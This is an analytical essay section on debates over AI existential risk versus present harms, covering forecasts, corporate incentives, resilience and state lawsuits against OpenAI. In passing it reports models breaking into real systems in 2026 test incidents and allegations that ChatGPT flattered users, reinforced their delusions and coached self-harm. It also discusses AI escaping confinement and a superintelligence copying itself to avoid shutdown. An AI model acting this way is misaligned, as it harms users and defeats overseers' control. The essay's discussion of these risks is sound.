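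*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the idea on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, participants also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

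The headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. People still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read. Only one result supports the critics: in the second study, these headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of 10. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The third study, with 4,800 people, instead found a small rise that could easily be due to chance, and its results make a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

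This is good evidence about how a few headlines affect public opinion. But respondents could rate every danger as serious, whereas a minister who gives money to one programme can't spend it on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Five headlines also can't show the effect of years of coverage.

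In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) concluded that the claim that existential risk distracts from present harms was largely unsupported. They drew partly on political evidence. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They accepted that some trade-offs were real. For example, removing bias from training data might do little to prevent an existential catastrophe. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter that Gebru and her colleagues criticised, but readers can check the bills and the order for themselves.

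Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* notes that policymakers turned away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit. It supports the shift, arguing that resources are limited and other AI risks are more urgent. That argument assumes that the two kinds of risk compete for money and time.

Speculative and present harms probably compete for staff inside companies, since a specialist working on engineered viruses can't work on something else. The objection that planning for speculative harms distracts from present ones is therefore weak when applied to the public, but it hasn't been tested for company budgets. Companies could help settle it by publishing how many people work on each kind of harm.

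### Who gains from dramatic risks

A company that warns its product might end civilisation also advertises the product's power. Nature's editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. It also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominated the debate. In Scientific American in 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender accused corporate laboratories of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios.

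Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, present or near. She also examines how people have used the idea, including to allocate resources. Her warning about a vague word is fair, but tests of specific abilities don't depend on that word. For example, a program that breaks into a browser endangers the browser's users regardless of what the program is called.

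Swoboda and colleagues doubt that warnings of catastrophe drew investment to AI. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success attracted the money, and that the rapid development that followed made people worry. They also note that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products. Telling governments that a product could kill everyone is a risky way to avoid regulation. Many people who signed the 2023 extinction statement were academics and others with no AI company to promote.

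Rules aimed at catastrophic risks could favour large firms. Licensing requirements and bans on open models would reduce the number of companies that can offer powerful AI, and compliance costs a small company a larger share of its income. California's SB 53 mostly avoids this problem by placing its main duties on large developers.

The strongest evidence of self-interest may be how companies describe their current models. A company gains most if people believe that future AI will be enormously powerful and that the model on sale today is safe. Anthropic's February 2026 report fits this pattern. It described the stakes of automated research as enormous but rated the present risk "very low", on evidence that METR found weak. Anthropic may well have been right on both points, but readers who suspect companies of exaggeration have as much reason to check the reassuring claims as the alarming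 ones.

A developer's commercial motive doesn't make its claims about risk false, but suspicion is reasonable when the only evidence comes from the company. The practical answer is outside testing. The British government's tests of hacking ability are more persuasive than a developer's word because the testers had no product to sell.

### Probabilities without a foundation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for scepticism about AI hype, object to governments basing policy on invented numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider how a forecaster could justify an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction.

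No past event is similar enough to extinction by AI for anyone to estimate its probability from records, as insurers do with car crashes. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by combining physics with the frequency of smaller impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates vary enormously. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for AI-caused extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The median among superforecasters was 0.38 per cent.

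A good track record also does little to show that a forecaster's estimates of rare events are accurate. Suppose two forecasters know the true odds of everything, but one never gives a probability below 1 per cent. She would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better. They also suspect that people who already fear AI are more likely to join the communities that forecast its risks.

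One objection is partly political. Restrictions on AI limit the freedom of people who may reasonably reject the beliefs behind those restrictions, so a government needs reasons it can explain, and an expert's feeling that the risk is 10 per cent does not count as one.

Molly Hickman's *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) defends using forecasts in policy. Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that people who give numerical forecasts can be held accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones such as economic effects, which happen soon enough to check, but the argument is much less convincing for extinction.

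Uncertainty also weakens some of their own claims. They write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in that claim either. The reader is right, though a government should still need stronger evidence to ban something than to fund a laboratory.

This objection does not undermine most developers' thresholds, which depend on what a model can do in tests rather than on the probability of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that forecasts may be useful to companies. Their argument applies more strongly to a law that restricts everyone based on a probability estimate, or to Anthropic's estimates for new biological weapons if a government used them to justify such a law.

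### What counts as speculative

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative only if nobody knows whether it is zero and further research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because the danger is certainly real and no measurement will show whether a war is coming.

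One objection is that catastrophic misalignment is speculative because an organisation would not give a system important decisions until it had proved reliable in less important ones. If a robot stole paperclips because someone told it to hurry, for example, the organisation would soon send it back to its designers.

The test incidents of 2026 partly support this, since companies paused work after their models broke into real systems. But those models had been reliable enough to come into wide use before anyone discovered how recklessly they could behave. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, makes the related objection that the least cautious users determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often before their hospitals had formally adopted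 it.

A scenario can also stop being speculative quickly. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026), a lawyer for plaintiffs suing AI companies, complains that predictions of catastrophe are still "rooted in sci-fi scenarios" that express fear and don't lead to realistic policy. His example is a newspaper article that imagines AI systems hacking their way out of confinement and designing a supervirus. He accepts that the hacking is already happening. Three years earlier, many readers would have considered it as speculative as the supervirus.

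### Resilience as the alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on *resilience*, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, whatever its source. For biological attacks, that means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. For cyberattacks, it means paying people to find flaws in the systems of hospitals, schools and power companies as well as technology firms.

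A model often can't determine whether a request is harmful. An email that persuades someone to click on a link could be marketing or phishing, and only the sender knows which. An email filter or a secure browser can stop the attack without identifying the sender's purpose. These defences also work against models that no law controls.

Kapoor and Narayanan developed the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They argue that programs have been freely available for years that find software flaws far faster than people do, and that defenders used them to make software safer. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would gain little time unless governments kept tightening them. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run, that the transition will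 not be smooth by default, and that attackers, unlike employers, aren't held back by how slowly organisations adopt AI.

By November they were conceding more about how quickly AI might advance. In their 2025 essay, they had expected automation to play a gradually increasing role in AI research, and had called superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They have begun testing AI agents on open-ended research and plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models. Expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced in the first tests. The three still think human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI affects society. They want resilience, which they call the most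 neglected defence, to become central.

The disagreement with developers has therefore narrowed. Both sides expect capable models and want stronger infrastructure. They differ mainly over how much to rely on controlling the models.

Supporters of resilience admit its weakness, which is that legislatures, agencies, hospitals and many others all have to act. According to the May essay, the American federal government is not known for doing this well. Restricting one company is easier. A few months' delay can be valuable if hospitals use the time to repair their systems, but otherwise it achieves very little. The evidence supports using both methods, with more money for resilience than it gets now.

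### What the lists leave out

*AI as Normal Technology* lists many large harms that fall short of sudden catastrophe, including concentrated power, mass job losses in particular occupations, inequality, surveillance and the erosion of trust. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI develops like earlier technologies, these harms will matter far more than the catastrophes developers plan for.

Of the risks missing from developers' lists, *concentration of power* is the closest to those already included. Anthropic raises it under automated research, but the threshold there depends on how much of the work AI can do and how fast, not on who controls the results. Some safeguards could make the problem worse. A developer that limits its best hacking model to selected users prevents some crime, but also decides who gets a powerful tool. A company can't judge neutrally whether it has become too powerful,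 so addressing this danger is more a job for a competition authority or a legislature than for a company's safety framework.

*Mass unemployment* could easily cause losses in the range OpenAI calls severe. If four million people each lost $50,000 a year in wages, the total would be $200 billion. But some of that money would reach other people through lower prices or higher profits, so it isn't all damage to the economy. Governments can usually see unemployment rising and respond with benefits, training or taxes. A test before release can't show how many employers will replace their staff. Kapoor and Narayanan noted that, as of May, American unemployment was below 5 per cent and employment was still rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. That is mildly reassuring about the effects of AI so far, but it is weak evidence about the effects of much better models.

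*Erosion of shared knowledge* is harder to detect. A society might gradually lose the ability to agree on facts because many AI systems give people different answers or fill the web with unreliable text. No single model would be responsible, which is a common problem with risks that accumulate. Researchers could at least track how accurate popular chatbots are on contested public questions and whether they give different users different facts. A regulator or a university could run these checks more credibly than the companies that make the chatbots.

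### Vulnerable users and the state lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, coached people to harm themselves and helped them plan violent attacks, including mass shootings (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and dozens of private suits are under way.

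The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would work with experts to add more. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, with stronger protections and parental controls.

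The cases also show that people don't always choose between present and future harms. The headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) includes the states' complaints about both hacking agents and harm to children.

OpenAI generally answers the charge of narrowness by saying that its Preparedness Framework covers only the most severe risks and that other policies cover the rest. This is reasonable as a way to organise the work, since a virologist is unlikely to be the right person to decide how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager.

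But harm to individual users could add up to a catastrophe by OpenAI's own definition. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and contributes to one death a year for every 250,000 of them. That would be 2,000 deaths a year, enough to meet OpenAI's threshold of "thousands". This rate is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. OpenAI could still keep such a risk off the list because it can change the model once the first cases appear, although the harm to the people in those cases would already be irreversible.

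More seriously, the other policies may not be as firm. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release when a model is rated "high" for biological weapons, but it has no equivalent requirement for harm to vulnerable users. OpenAI could add one without calling that harm a catastrophic risk. Before each release, testers could simulate long conversations with distressed or delusional people and measure how often the model makes things worse. If the new model did worse than the old one, the company would have to fix it before release. Unlike unemployment, this harm happens largely inside conversations, so a developer can test for much of it.

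### The case for preparing early

The best argument for planning ahead is that some mistakes can't be corrected. In *Nature and the machines* (2023), Huw Price and Matthew Connelly accuse *Nature*'s editors of failing to consider what would happen if they were wrong. People who dismiss a catastrophe that is coming may not get another chance, whereas unnecessary preparation wastes money.

Swoboda and colleagues apply this to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in almost every field. Some sceptics reply that people could turn it off or decline to build it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that anyone could reliably turn it off, because it might copy itself or become essential to power grids and banks. They think declining to build it is more promising, but developers would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop. No leading laboratory joined the pause requested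 in the 2023 letter. Companies will sometimes stop on their own after something goes wrong, as they did in 2026, but those pauses lasted only weeks and involved no common agreement.

The cost-of-error argument can justify too much, because even a tiny chance of a bad enough disaster seems to warrant any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that the chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. One way to avoid justifying any expense is to ask how likely a disaster must be before a particular measure is worth its cost.

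Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and a measure would halve the damage. If the measure costs $1 billion, it pays for itself when the chance of disaster is above 1 in 500. If it costs $10 million, a chance of 1 in 50,000 is enough. Anthropic's rough range for new biological weapons runs from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. The $10 million measure is worth buying anywhere in that range, but the $1 billion measure is worth buying only if the chance is above 1 in 500.

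Weak evidence can justify early, inexpensive work such as writing threat models, building tests and planning for an emergency. Developers need stronger evidence before they withhold a useful model for months, and governments need even stronger evidence before they ban one. The case for starting early is strongest where defences take a long time to prepare, as vaccines do.

### Where the same safeguards serve both

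*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing systems can magnify other threats to humanity. For instance, people who no longer trust health officials would be harder to protect in an epidemic, whether or not AI helped cause it. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), likewise argue that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

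Some safeguards address both present harms and speculative ones. A system that looks for patterns across thousands of accounts can uncover both a dating fraud and a cyberattack split into harmless-looking requests. Legal protection for whistleblowers helps an employee who sees a company hide harm to children as much as one who sees it hide a failed weapons test. The transparency that Gebru and her colleagues asked for in 2023 would help outsiders check every category of risk on a developer's list.

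Other safeguards, such as parental controls and filters for questions about nerve agents, help with only one kind of harm. Sometimes reducing one kind of harm conflicts with reducing another. Open models limit the concentration of power by letting more companies compete and more researchers look for flaws, but nobody can withdraw an open model that turns out to help people make weapons. A government can put off some of these choices by first funding the safeguards that help with both kinds of harm, but it will still have to decide whether to allow the release of such a model.
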